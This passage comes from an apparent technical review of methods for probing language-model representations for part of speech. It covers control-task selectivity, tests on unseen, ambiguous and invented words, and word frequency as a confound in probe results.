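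Memorisation can also produce a short description length when words recur often. In the invented data set of ten nouns and ten verbs that each occur 50 times, an ideal memoriser that needs to see each word only once would need one bit for each new word and none afterwards. It would encode the 1,000 labels in 20 bits, a compression ratio of 50. A probe that found a property shared by all the nouns might need only a few bits, but both results would look excellent. If the data set consisted of 1,000 different words instead, the memoriser would need the full 1,000 bits.

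A control task also helps here. The memoriser needs 20 bits for the real tags and 20 for the random labels, while a probe that relies on a shared property needs far more for the random labels. This difference in bits distinguishes the two probes even when both have a good compression ratio on the real tags.

### Selectivity in newer models

Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, applied control tasks to 25 models, from BERT to Llama-3.1-8B, in English, Chinese, German, French, Russian and Turkish. They trained probes to predict a word's inflection, such as plural or past tense, and its lexeme, the dictionary word it belongs to ("walk" for "walked"). They report selectivity of about 40 to 60 points for inflection and close to zero for lexemes. As with ELMo, linear probes were usually more selective than MLPs.

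In English, the inflection task is a part-of-speech task with finer labels. The probe chooses among eight classes: singular and plural for nouns; base form, past and third person for verbs; and positive, comparative and superlative for adjectives. The singular and plural counts add up to 27,111, the number of nouns in the data. The verb counts likewise add up to the number of verbs, and the adjective counts to the number of adjectives.

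The next table gives results for linear probes at the earliest layer tested, where context has had the least effect, and halfway through each model. Control accuracy is the reported accuracy minus the reported selectivity.

| Model | Numbers per vector | Control, earliest layer | Selectivity, earliest layer | Control, halfway | Selectivity, halfway |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 768 | 58.6% | 34.8 | 42.1% | 55.6 |
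| GPT-2-XL | 1,600 | 64.0% | 28.9 | 42.4% | 54.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2,304 | 80.5% | 13.1 | 39.8% | 56.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 87.1% | 4.1 | 49.2% | 48.2 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 92.5% | 1.7 | 55.8% | 41.6 |

At the earliest layer, models with longer vectors tend to have lower selectivity. A linear probe has more weights when the vectors are longer, so it can memorise more words. The pattern isn't perfect, since OLMo-2-7B also has 4,096 numbers per vector but a control accuracy of only 77%. Even so, the pattern makes selectivity a poor way to compare models of different sizes.

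Between the earliest layer and the middle, accuracy on inflection rises by only 3 to 6 points in these five models, while control accuracy falls by 17 to 41. So most of the increase in selectivity again comes from words becoming harder to recognise. The inflection results are good evidence that a linear probe can still recover inflection as this happens, but not that the middle layers encode it ten or twenty times better than the first.

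The way the control labels were drawn also affects the figures. Li and Subramani describe them as "a random class label" for each word form, which could mean that all eight classes were equally likely or that they were drawn in proportion to their frequency. The results suggest they were equally likely. In the last layer of DeBERTa-v3-Large, control accuracy works out to 27%. If the labels had been drawn in proportion to class frequency, a probe that always predicted the most common label would have scored about 36%.

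When control labels are drawn evenly, the majority baseline is about 12.5% on the control task and 36% on the real one, so selectivity partly reflects the class prior. A probe that had learned only the class shares would have a selectivity of about 24 points. The effect is smaller for a probe that recognises many words. As a rough estimate, if we assume that the Llama probe halfway through the model recognises some tokens and guesses the most common label for the rest, its control accuracy of 49% would mean that it recognises 42% of tokens. If the control labels followed the class shares, it would score 63% on the control task and its selectivity would be 34 points instead of 48, which is almost a third lower but still substantial.

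Selectivity near zero is weak evidence that high accuracy on lexemes comes mostly from surface correlations, which is how Li and Subramani interpret it. A lexeme is almost the identity of the word, and that identity is what a probe needs for the control task. In Chinese, the data contain 11,237 word forms and 11,184 lexemes, so the real labels are almost as specific to each word as the random ones. Selectivity was therefore almost certain to be near zero, however well the models encode lexemes, and for linear probes it stays within half a point of zero at every depth.

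A probe can benefit from grouping forms that share a lexeme. Russian has almost three forms per lexeme in these data, and its selectivity in the Qwen models is 15 to 22 points after the earliest layer. English has 1.5 forms per lexeme, and its selectivity is mostly between 10 and 20 points. Turkish doesn't fit this pattern, because it has about three forms per lexeme but selectivity close to zero in the Qwen models.

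Errors on inflection are concentrated in rare classes. Averaged over layers, the linear probes for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct labelled 97% of singular nouns correctly, but only 65% of comparatives and 63% of superlatives. Those two classes make up little more than 1% of the test words, so overall accuracy is still 94.5%, while balanced accuracy is 85.1% (both calculated from the results for each class). These errors barely affect selectivity, because it is ordinary accuracy on the real task minus ordinary accuracy on the control task. Using balanced accuracy for both tasks would give rare classes the same weight as common ones.

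## Tests on unseen and ambiguous words

Selectivity depends on how well a probe can memorise random labels, so it is only indirect evidence of whether the probe memorised the real ones. A more direct test uses words that never occurred in the probe's training data, for which it has no stored label, and familiar words with a less usual tag, for which the stored label is wrong. Suppose the training sentences contain "garden" only as a noun and don't contain "mango" at all. A probe that relies on stored labels will have to guess the tag of "mango", and it will mislabel "garden" in "They garden at weekends".

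### Comparing seen and unseen words fairly

The obvious test compares accuracy on words that occurred in the probe's training sentences with accuracy on words that did not, but this is unfair because unseen words are mostly rare. A language model is trained on fewer examples of rare words, so its vectors for them may be poorer. A probe that memorised nothing might then label 98% of common words and 90% of rare ones correctly, and the 8-point gap would look like memorisation. The two groups would also differ in their tags, since nearly all determiners would be seen, while most unseen words would be nouns and names.

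*Measuring Memorization Effect in Word-Level Neural Networks Probing* solves this with two sets of words that differ only by chance:

1. Split the training sentences at random into two halves, A and B.
2. Train the probe on A only.
3. Apply it to the test sentences.
4. Call a word seen if it occurs in A but not in B.
5. Call a word unseen if it occurs in B but not in A.
6. Compare the probe's accuracy on seen and unseen words in the test sentences, and ignore all other words.

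Each word is equally likely to end up in either set, so on average the two sets have the same word frequencies and mixture of tags. Any consistent gap in accuracy must come from training the probe on only one of them. The researchers repeat the procedure with new random splits and pool the results, because a single split can be unbalanced.

They tried the method on a Czech-to-English translation model, repeating it ten times for each training size. The table gives the accuracy of linear probes on the encoder's contextual output states and on its static input vectors. Because of rounding, gaps may differ by 0.1 from the differences between the accuracies shown.

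| Training sentences | Contextual: seen | Contextual: unseen | Gap | Static: seen | Static: unseen | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 90.5% | 87.3% | 3.3 | 98.5% | 74.3% | 24.1 |
| 100 | 89.1% | 86.8% | 2.3 | 97.0% | 78.0% | 19.0 |
| 500 | 93.9% | 92.8% | 1.1 | 97.6% | 80.5% | 17.1 |
| 1,000 | 94.7% | 93.9% | 0.8 | 97.0% | 82.8% | 14.2 |
| 5,000 | 95.5% | 94.9% | 0.7 | 96.2% | 84.7% | 11.4 |
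| 10,000 | 95.7% | 95.5% | 0.2 | 95.2% | 85.3% | 10.0 |
| 30,000 | 95.8% | 95.9% | 0.0 | 93.5% | 88.0% | 5.4 |

With static vectors, more data narrows the gap in accuracy between seen and unseen words. Accuracy on seen words falls, probably because the linear probe has more words than it can store. Accuracy on unseen words rises as the probe gets more examples of what words with the same tag have in common. With contextual vectors, the gap is small from the start and then disappears. The 3.3-point gap at 50 sentences is uncertain, since accuracy on unseen words had a standard deviation of 5.6 points across repetitions.

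The same experiment also tests an MLP, a more flexible probe. With contextual vectors and 30,000 sentences, it labels 97.7% of seen words correctly, about 2 points more than the linear probe. On unseen words it labels 96.1% correctly, only 0.2 points more than the linear probe, so nearly all of its advantage on seen words comes from memorising them. With static vectors, memorisation doesn't explain all of the MLP's advantage, because it labels 94.2% of unseen words correctly and the linear probe labels only 88.0%.

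### Which words the method leaves out

A word qualifies as seen only if all the training sentences that contain it fall into half A. If n sentences contain it, the probability of this is about

(1/2)ⁿ

and the probability that it qualifies as unseen is the same. For a word in one sentence, each probability is 50%. It is 3% for a word in five sentences and 0.1% for a word in ten. "The" will never qualify.

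*Measuring Memorization Effect in Word-Level Neural Networks Probing* defends leaving out very common words by arguing that a model probably treats many of them as special cases anyway. But it acknowledges that having few medium-frequency words, such as ordinary nouns and verbs, is a shortcoming.

Because of this omission, the gap of 0.0 shows only that the probe had not memorised rare words. A linear probe has limited room for stored labels, and training would use that room for common words first, because they contribute most to the loss. The rows of the table also test different words. With 50 sentences, a fairly common word can be missing from one half, whereas with 30,000 only rare words can be.

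This may explain an apparent conflict with Hewitt and Liang. They made memorisation harder for an MLP by giving it fewer training sentences, but here the gap is widest with the fewest training sentences. Their control task counts every token, including all the common words that the symmetric method ignores.

### Splitting the vocabulary

A researcher can test a probe on common words it did not see in training by dividing the vocabulary instead of the sentences. Bisazza and Tump (2018), in *The Lazy Encoder*, did this for models that translate French into Italian, German or English. They assigned 15,000 word types to training and another 15,000 to testing. The translation model still processed whole sentences, but the probe was trained only on tokens of the first group and tested only on tokens of the second. They averaged the results over five random splits.

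They made the split because of a check on static vectors. They gave a random half of the vocabulary one label and the other half another, then trained probes on ordinary data in which training and test words overlapped. A linear probe predicted the meaningless label with 86% accuracy and a nonlinear one with 98%. The linear probe's accuracy is about what it would reach by memorizing labels for 1,000 words, one for each number in a vector. Labels for the 1,000 most common of 30,000 word types would cover about 69% of tokens under Zipf's law, and guessing the rest at 50% would bring the total to 84%.

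Bisazza and Tump found that when probes were trained and tested on different words, static vectors predicted the gender, number and tense of French words no better than the majority baseline, even for frequent words. Contextual states did clearly better on all three features. The French result doesn't carry over to parts of speech such as nouns and verbs, since a linear probe on the Czech static vectors tagged 88% of unseen words correctly. But it does show that overlap between training and test vocabularies can by itself make vectors appear to contain grammatical information.

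Vocabulary splits can leak information about test words into training. If "garden" is a training word and "walk" a test word, the probe may still train on the vector of "garden" in "They walk in the garden", and that vector can contain a trace of "walk". The symmetric method avoids this leak because none of its training sentences contain an unseen word. The leak is probably minor for tags, because the probe never receives the label of "walk" itself.

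*Finding Structure in Language Models* (Jumelet, 2024) describes a test of a part-of-speech probe on words outside its training vocabulary, first published in *Transparency at the Source* (2023). The model was a small version of DeBERTa, a relative of BERT, trained on 7.5 million artificial sentences. The researchers sampled these sentences from a probabilistic grammar they had derived from 500,000 sentences in books. The probe's accuracy on the unseen words levelled off at around 90% after 40% of the model's training. Tags were equally easy to predict from about the third of the model's eight layers upwards.

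That is good evidence for a category shared by many words, because the model treated every word as a single unit and the probe couldn't use spelling. But the artificial text lacked some of the links in meaning between words that real text contains. A model trained on it has to rely more on grammar, which may make tags unusually easy for a probe to read.

Jumelet also found that the probe did worse on tokens for which the model's predictions were further from the grammar's true probabilities (a rank correlation of −0.51), and concluded that good predictions require a representation of part of speech. Word rarity could also explain this correlation, since both the model and the probe may do worse on rare words.

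### Removing the easy test items

Another approach keeps the usual training data but deletes test items that a probe could get right by memorising that data. Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, did this for 17 edge probing test sets, in which a classifier labels a word, a phrase or a pair of phrases from the model's vectors alone. The table gives results for linear probes on BERT and on an untrained copy with random weights. The accuracies before removal are calculated from the relative falls reported in the paper.

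| Test set | Items removed | BERT, before | BERT, after | Untrained, before | Untrained, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English Web Treebank | 89.7% | 94.4% | 79.7% | 63.5% | 25.9% |
| Penn Treebank | 97.1% | 96.8% | 83.3% | 66.0% | 24.8% |
| OntoNotes | 98.1% | 96.5% | 81.6% | 62.1% | 17.4% |

BERT's lead over its untrained copy grew from 31–34 points to 54–64. Memorisation had therefore hidden much of the effect of training. RoBERTa gave similar results, with 83–84% after removal, compared with 17–25% for its untrained copy.

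The filter probably removed every word that occurred in the training data with its test tag, and left mostly new words. Ray Choudhury and Kalra describe the removed items as words that occur there with only one label. But such words can't make up 97% of the test, because a lookup table gets only about 90% of Penn Treebank tokens right, and that includes some ambiguous words.

If so, the remaining words are rare, and the fall in BERT's own accuracy is as hard to interpret as any comparison between ordinary seen and unseen words. The comparison between the trained and untrained models doesn't have this problem, because both are tested on the same words. Their scores should still be compared with a majority baseline calculated on those words. Names and common nouns make up a large share of new words, so always guessing one of these tags could beat the untrained model.

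### Accuracy on the less usual tag

Unseen words test whether the representation encodes a category that many words share. Testing whether it assigns categories by context requires familiar words in their less common roles. Let m(w) be the tag that word type w carries most often in the probe's training data. A held-out token of w is a minority-tag token if its correct tag is not m(w), and minority-tag accuracy is the share of these tokens that the probe labels correctly. The most-frequent-tag baseline always predicts m(w), so it scores zero on these tokens.

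The table compares three hypothetical probes on a word that is a noun in 90 of its 100 held-out occurrences and a verb in the other 10.

| Probe | Nouns correct, of 90 | Verbs correct, of 10 | Overall accuracy | Minority-tag accuracy | Average of noun and verb recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers NOUN | 90 | 0 | 90% | 0% | 50% |
| Uses context, with some errors | 80 | 9 | 89% | 90% | 89% |
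| Always answers VERB | 0 | 10 | 10% | 100% | 50% |

The probe that ignores context gets every verb wrong, yet its overall accuracy is slightly higher than that of the probe that uses context. Minority-tag accuracy reveals this failure, but it is misleading on its own because a probe that always predicts each word's less common tag would score perfectly. It should therefore be reported alongside accuracy on the same words in their usual role.

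Over a whole treebank, a high enough score does guarantee some success on minority-tag tokens. If these make up a share q of the data and the probe's overall error rate is e, the worst case is that all its errors fall on them. So

minority-tag accuracy ≥ 1 − e/q

The same reasoning applies to any set of tokens that a baseline gets wrong. Zhang and Bowman's lookup table was wrong on 10.1% of Penn Treebank tokens, including new words. If it had the same error rate on Hewitt and Liang's test sentences, their linear probe, which was wrong on 2.8% of tokens, must have been right on at least 72% of the tokens that the table missed. The lower bound is much weaker for layer 30 of Llama-3-8B. The probe on the input embeddings was wrong on 12% of tokens and the probe on layer 30 was wrong on 8%, so the layer 30 probe may have been right on as few as a third of the tokens that the embedding probe missed.

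Annotation mistakes can distort minority-tag accuracy. If an annotator mislabels one occurrence of a word that always has the same tag, that occurrence is counted as a minority-tag token. If 5% of tokens really have a minority tag and another 1% are mistakes of this kind, a sixth of the minority-tag tokens are mislabeled, and a perfect probe would score only 83% on them. Requiring each word to occur several times with each tag reduces the problem. Houghton and colleagues' 78 words meet such a requirement, with at least ten noun and ten verb uses each.

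### Test sets for nouns and verbs

Ordinary text contains few difficult cases, so researchers have collected them. Elkahky, Webster and colleagues (2018), in *A Challenge Set and Methods for Noun-Verb Ambiguity*, gathered more than 30,000 natural examples in which the choice between noun and verb is not trivial. They tested taggers, which are complete systems for labelling text, rather than probes of a frozen model. Accuracy on the Penn Treebank, a standard test set, had been above 97% since 2002. Taggers that differed by less than one point there ranged from 57% to 75% on the new examples. Contextual word vectors and extra training data aimed at this ambiguity raised the best tagger's accuracy to 89%.

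Probes could show the same pattern. Probes trained on two different layers might both reach 97% accuracy on a treebank but differ widely in how well they separate the noun and verb uses of one word.

A change of tag often brings a change of meaning, so ambiguous words make cleaner tests when their meanings under the two tags are close. A ring on a finger has little to do with ringing a friend, so a probe could tell the noun from the verb by topic. The noun and verb uses of "work" are much closer. Li (2022), in *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models*, collected five human ratings of how similar the noun and verb meanings are for each of 138 English words. A researcher could use such ratings to choose words whose meaning hardly changes, or to check whether a probe's accuracy falls as the meanings get closer.

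The test is also possible outside English. Li measured how often words serve as both noun and verb in 37 languages with at least 100,000 annotated tokens, and 27 exceeded a 2.5% threshold for both nouns and verbs.

### Invented words

An invented word is new to both the language model and the probe. The idea of testing with invented words comes from research on children. Houghton and colleagues cite Berko's 1958 work, which showed that children can apply an ending they know to words they have never encountered.

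Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, used invented words to test probes for sentence structure. They replaced the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in the English Web Treebank's test sentences with made-up words that had matching endings. They called the results Jabberwocky sentences, after Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem. The probes, trained on normal sentences, had to predict which words were grammatically connected. Each sentence kept its structure, so any loss of accuracy had to come from the change of words.

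All the probes on BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa did worse. The share of connections that one type of probe found fell by 15.4 percentage points on average, though with BERT it was still 20.4 points above a baseline built from static vectors and word positions. With another type of probe, BERT's lead over a baseline that ignored the words fell by 53% and RoBERTa's by 77%. GPT-2 did slightly worse than connecting each word to the next.

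The probes had evidently relied on the words themselves as well as on structure. But Hall Maudslay and Cotterell do not conclude that the models know less grammar than people thought, because the problem may be in the probes. A fairer test would also train the probes on Jabberwocky sentences, but that would take more invented words than the researchers had. The models may also compute poorer vectors for sentences unlike anything in their training text. These sentences would be easier for a part-of-speech probe, because the invented words keep endings such as "-s" and "-ing".

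Another kind of test removes spelling cues and doesn't need a probe. The researcher adds a new token to the model's vocabulary with a random vector and trains that vector on a phrase that reveals the token's category. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023) gives the examples "the blick", where "blick" is probably a noun, and "they dax", where "dax" is probably a verb. A model that has generalised should then assign a higher probability to "I went to a blick" than to "I went to a dax".

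Kim and Smolensky found in 2021 that BERT could do this for nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, but it needed up to 50 rounds of training at a high learning rate, according to *Investigating grammatical abstraction in language models using few-shot learning* (2024). So much training on one phrase makes the result a less impressive example of quick learning, but the new vector still had to end up somewhere that BERT treats as noun-like or verb-like.

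*Abstraction via exemplars?* (2023) tested this more directly. The experimenters located the regions that known nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs occupy in a two-dimensional summary of BERT's input vectors, then placed new tokens in those regions without further training. BERT chose correctly between a new noun and a new verb 81% of the time, and between a new adjective and a new adverb 93% of the time. The new tokens had never appeared in any text, so BERT could only have used their position among the known words. BERT's own predictions therefore support the claim that the vectors contain a category shared by many words.

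*A systematic framework for generating novel experimental hypotheses from language models* (2024) taught models an invented verb and compared its probability in 200 sentences that call for a verb with its probability in 200 that call for a noun or an adjective. It then kept the version of the verb's vector that gave the largest difference. This is reasonable preparation for a later experiment, but because the vector was chosen for its score, that score would overstate how readily the models recognise a new verb.

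Jian and Manning (2026), in *Humans and transformer LMs*, tracked the next-word predictions of GPT-2 small during training. When the model learned a construction, its predictions showed behaviour common to a whole class of words before behaviour specific to individual words. This counts against the idea that the model's categories only summarise what it has learned word by word. GPT-2 small is a 2019 design, though, and much larger models may learn in a different order.

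### Cues from spelling and neighbouring words

A probe can pass a test on unseen words by recognising parts of them. An English word that ends in "-ness" is almost certainly a noun, and one that ends in "-ize" is usually a verb. Modern tokenizers make such cues easy to use. For example, a probe that has stored a label for the subword "istics" could tag "linguistics" without having seen that word in training. The Czech, French and artificial-language experiments avoided this problem by treating each word as a unit, but BERT and current models use subwords.

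Even a modest number of informative endings would help a probe a lot. If endings identified the tags of 60% of new words and the probe guessed half of the others correctly, it would score 80%, about the same as BERT after memorisable items are removed. Researchers can measure this effect by training a probe on the static vectors of a word's subwords and testing it on the same unseen words. A stricter vocabulary split would also keep words with the same final subword on the same side.

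Tests on ambiguous words have a different weakness. The word is spelled the same in both roles, but its vector can contain traces of neighbours such as "the" or "they", which a linear probe can use. The probe could do well on minority-tag tokens even if the model had never combined "they" and "work" into anything like a verb. A probe trained on the static vectors of the word and its two neighbours gives a baseline for this strategy.

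Sentences with identical neighbours provide a harder test:

- They praised her work.
- They let her work.

In both sentences, "work" comes after "her" and before a full stop, so the words and punctuation next to it don't show whether it is a noun or a verb. A probe could still rely on information carried over from "let", two words earlier. Using different verbs in the training and test sentences would stop the probe from memorising that cue.

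A researcher can also combine the tests on unseen and ambiguous words. A probe could train on 39 of Houghton and colleagues' 78 words and be tested on the other 39, with ten noun and ten verb uses of each. The 780 test tokens would all be of words new to the probe. Both tags would be equally common for every word, so neither the word's identity nor its ending would favour either tag, and always giving the same answer would score exactly 50%.

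## Word frequency as a signal inside the representation

A probe could separate many determiners from many nouns using only the word frequency encoded in their vectors, even when the words were not in its training data. This works only if hidden states encode word frequency and frequency predicts the tag in question.

### Frequency in BERT and its relatives

The most direct evidence that hidden states encode the frequency of the input word comes from older models. In *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022) studied dimensions of the hidden state where a model's weights are unusually large in layer after layer. BERT-base has two such outliers among its 768 dimensions, 308 and 381. For each subword in a set of Wikipedia articles, they compared the size of the values in these two dimensions with the subword's frequency in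 text similar to BERT's training data.

The correlation with word frequency was much higher at positions 308 and 381 than at randomly chosen positions. At position 308 it was strong in the first layers and faded towards the end, while at position 381 it peaked in the middle layers. RoBERTa has a similar pair of positions. If the value at such a position keeps the same sign for most words, a linear probe can recover frequency from it with a single weight.

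BERT also depends on these positions. Disabling both lowered its accuracy on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, from 84.5% to 58.4%. It also made BERT guess common words more often when filling in hidden words, and shifted its guesses towards nouns, punctuation, symbols and adpositions. A position linked to frequency can therefore also affect the parts of speech of the words the model predicts.

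*How is BERT surprised?* (2021) found a similar change across layers by fitting a multivariate Gaussian to the token vectors of each layer. Common tokens lay near the centre and rare ones further out. In BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, distance from the centre correlated strongly with log frequency in the lower layers and more weakly in the upper ones. A linear probe can't compute this distance, so this result alone doesn't show that it could read frequency. However, plots of RoBERTa's vectors in Li's thesis show rare and common tokens in different regions, which a linear probe may be able to separate.

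*Norm of Mean Contextualized Embeddings Determines their Variance* (2024) found that, across six models, common words have shorter average vectors and vary more between occurrences. A probe receives one occurrence at a time, so it cannot measure either property directly. The extra variation may explain why a linear probe in *Frequency-based Distortions in Contextualized Word Embeddings* (2021) was worse at identifying common words from their BERT vectors. In an ordinary treebank, though, a probe trains on so many examples of "the" that it can probably recognise the word anyway.

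### Frequency in newer models

Newer models also encode frequency in their static vectors. Papadimitriou and Prince (2025), in *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training*, examined 339 training checkpoints of Pythia-12B and OLMo-7B. They measured how closely similarity between input vectors matched similarity in word frequency rank, and found that the match grew steadily throughout training. In Pythia, the match between vector similarity and part of speech peaked after about 15% of training. They acknowledge that their method can't separate the effect of frequency from that of being a function word.

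*Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) found that the numbers within a subword's input vector varied more for rare subwords than for common ones (a rank correlation of −0.63 between variance and frequency). A model's first processing step usually rescales the vectors to remove such differences in variance, but some frequency information could still be recovered from the rescaled vectors.

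The evidence is even stronger for the output table, which holds one vector for each subword and turns the last hidden state into scores for the next subword. In *The Direction of Ignorance*, Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026) predicted each subword's log frequency from a weighted sum of the numbers in its output vector. They turned these sums into probabilities and compared them with the subwords' actual shares of a large text collection, using a scale where 0 is an exact match and 1 is as bad as treating all subwords as equally common. Untrained models scored close to 1, while trained Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Pythia models all scored low. Most of Pythia's improvement came within the first few hundred training steps. *Understanding Token Probability Encoding in Output Embeddings* (2024) had already found a direction in the output vectors that tracks frequency and reported that models learn these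 frequencies very early in training.

Llama-3.2-3B uses the same table for input and output, so its static input vectors must also contain log frequency in a form a linear probe can read. Pythia has separate tables, so a result for one table may not hold for the other.

In the last layer of a left-to-right model, the frequency signal largely concerns the next word. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*, looked for outlier dimensions in the last layers of eight models and found 36 among Pythia-12B's 5,120. Setting these to zero lowered the model's accuracy at predicting the next word from 43.0% to 34.3%, and raised the number of different subwords it predicted from 7,504 to 11,116. In five of the models, the outliers clearly favoured common words such as "the". (Disabling BERT's outliers had the opposite effect, which Macocco and colleagues suggest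 may come from differences in architecture and in how researchers select the outliers.)

The next word's likely frequency gives a probe a clue to the current word's tag. After "the", a model predicts a noun or an adjective, which is usually rarer than "the". After a verb, it may predict "the". Two occurrences of "love" have the same word frequency but can differ in the expected frequency of the next word, so controlling for the word's own frequency would not remove this signal.

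A researcher can check whether a given layer of a model encodes word frequency by training a linear regression to predict the input word's log frequency from its hidden state at that layer. The test words must not occur in the regression's training data, because the regression could otherwise memorise the frequency of "the" as easily as a probe memorises its tag.

### When frequency predicts the tag

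Frequency is a good clue for telling determiners from nouns. No noun in the English Web Treebank is nearly as common as "the", so a frequency threshold just below "the" achieves the same balanced accuracy as recognising that one word, 74.5%.

A lower threshold classifies more determiners correctly. The treebank has only 42 other determiner types, so those that occur 100 times or fewer account for at most 4,200 of the 20,096 determiner tokens. A threshold at 100 occurrences therefore classifies at least 79% of determiners correctly. If we assume that words above that threshold account for a fifth of noun tokens, balanced accuracy would be about 80% or more.

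Nouns and verbs overlap much more. Both include very common words, such as "time" and "go", and thousands of rare ones. The class shares alone don't determine how well frequency separates them, but bell curves can show the effect of a small difference. Suppose that the log frequencies of noun and verb tokens have equal spread and that their means are d standard deviations apart. With a threshold halfway between the means, balanced accuracy is

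Φ(d/2)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. The table uses the treebank's tag counts and two assumed values of d.

| Task for a frequency-only probe | Majority baseline | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determiners or nouns, threshold just below "the" | 68.2% | 83.8% | 74.5% |
| Nouns or verbs, means 0.2 standard deviations apart | 60.7% | 60.8% | 54.0% |
| Nouns or verbs, means 0.5 standard deviations apart | 60.7% | 63.2% | 59.9% |

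For nouns and verbs, the accuracy column uses the threshold suited to the actual tag counts, and the last column uses the halfway threshold. Even the larger difference raises accuracy only 2.5 points above the majority baseline.

For ambiguous words, frequency is no help at all. "Work" is equally common in both of its uses because it is the same word.

Frequency alone also explains little of a high score over a full tagset. When log frequency is the only input, each tag's score is a linear function of it, so each tag can score highest in at most one stretch of the frequency scale. A probe that labeled words at least as common as "the" as determiners and everything else as nouns would be correct on 20.8% of the treebank, compared with 16.9% for labeling everything a noun. Some other division of the scale may do better, but determiners, punctuation, pronouns and prepositions all overlap at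 the common end.

A nonlinear probe given only word frequency could score much higher than a linear one, because an exact frequency nearly identifies a common word. For example, few other words are exactly as frequent as "of". The probe could store a part-of-speech tag for each frequency, which amounts to memorising the words. A frequency-only baseline should therefore be no more flexible than the probe it accompanies.

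### Related effects of frequency

The frequency of a phrase can change a probe's score even when the word stays the same. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (Houghton, Zhou and Pluth, 2026) trained linear classifiers on 1,000 occurrences of "up" as a preposition and 1,000 other tokens from the same sentences, and tested them on "up" in phrases such as "pick up". The test covered 4,081 such phrases for OLMo-3 7B and 1,039 for three small models trained on 150 million tokens.

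In all four models, the classifier's score for "up" fell as the phrase became more frequent and as "up" became more predictable from the verb. Houghton and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the models store frequent phrases as wholes. The frequency of "up" is the same throughout, so it can't explain the fall, and matching words by frequency would not remove the effect.

The result is weak evidence about prepositions as a class. "Up" was the only preposition among the positive examples, so the classifier may have learned to recognise that word. "Up" also has a different role in "pick up" than in "walk up the hill". To address this, the same researchers added 1,000 words such as "cup" and "puppy" to the positive examples. The effect of frequency remained in all four models, but the effect of predictability disappeared in the smallest and reversed in another. This weakens the objection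 but doesn't remove it, because the prepositional examples stayed in the training data.

Frequency may also affect whether a linear method can find information at all. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied factual relations, such as the one between a country and its capital. For each relation, they fitted one linear map from the subject's hidden state to the object's. They then used the map to edit the subject's hidden state and counted how often the model's answer changed as intended. In the OLMo models, this success rate correlated at 0.82 with how often subject and object occurred together in the training text, and at 0.66 with the subject's frequency alone.

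The edits' average success rate generally exceeded 90% once the pairs in a relation had occurred together about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for OLMo-1B. Stars and their constellations occurred together only about 21 times per pair. OLMo-7B answered 84% of the questions about them correctly after five examples, but the edits succeeded only 44% of the time. If parts of speech behaved similarly, which Merullo and colleagues did not test, a linear probe could fail on rare words that the model handles well.

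Behavioural tests suggest that models handle much of the grammar of rare words. In *FreqBLiMP*, White and Arase (2026) generated 67,000 pairs of sentences in each of three word-frequency ranges. Only one sentence in each pair is grammatical, as with "The jockeys antagonize this reformist" and the same sentence with "these". The common words occur roughly 3,000 to 300,000 times per billion words of text, and the rarest roughly 16 to 160 times.

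Seven base models gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability in 76–79% of sentence pairs with common words. With the rarest words, accuracy fell by only 0.6 to 2.6 points. It fell least for agreement and other patterns marked by word endings, and more for patterns that depend on knowledge of a particular word, such as whether a verb can be passive. The test doesn't show how the hidden states encode tags, but the results give a reason to suspect the probe if its accuracy on rare words collapses in one of these models.

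A researcher can also test a competing explanation by comparing its scores with the probe's. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* compared the probability that the model gives each sentence, averaged over its subwords, with the scores of probes trained to separate 50,000 ordinary sentences from copies with words inserted, deleted or shuffled. The two scores correlated only weakly. The probes were better at detecting ungrammatical sentences, while probability was better at detecting implausible ones.

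This double difference is stronger evidence than the weak correlation, because a noisy copy of the probability score would have done worse on both tasks. Sentence probability depends on much more than word frequency, so the result doesn't rule out a frequency confound in part-of-speech probes. A researcher could easily adapt the comparison to look for one by checking whether the probe's noun score rises or falls with log frequency among nouns alone, then repeating the check among verbs. A clear trend would suggest a confound, although poorer vectors for rare words could also produce that trend.

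### Baselines, matching and frequency bands

The simplest control is a frequency-only baseline, a probe whose only input is log frequency, trained and tested on the same tokens as the real probe. It shows how much frequency could contribute, but not whether the real probe uses it. Conditional probing with log frequency as the baseline input measures how much the hidden state adds beyond frequency.

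Either method needs good word counts. The training texts of Pythia and OLMo are public, but for many other models the counts must come from another corpus. Papadimitriou and Prince used counts from a large web corpus even for open models, because counting words in every training text takes a lot of computation, and Macocco and colleagues used Wikipedia text. Errors in such counts make frequency look less useful than it is, so the hidden state's apparent advantage in the comparison may partly reflect frequency information that the counts missed.

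Frequency matching removes the difference in word frequency between tags. For each noun token, the researcher selects a verb token with about the same log frequency, so a probe trained only on frequency performs at chance. This works well for nouns and verbs because their frequency ranges overlap.

Matching words by frequency works badly for function words, which have few or no rare counterparts. "The" occurs about 39,000 times per million words in the English Web Treebank. No noun is that frequent, so the researcher must discard "the", along with "a". This leaves a comparison between unusually rare determiners and unusually common nouns. White and Arase likewise varied only nouns, verbs and adjectives and left function words unchanged.

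Matching words on frequency doesn't match them on other properties, such as length. *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally* (2025) reports a correlation of −0.7 between word frequency and word length, so frequency accounts for only about half of the variance in length (r² = 0.49). Nouns and verbs matched on frequency can still differ in length, and therefore in how many subwords the tokenizer splits them into.

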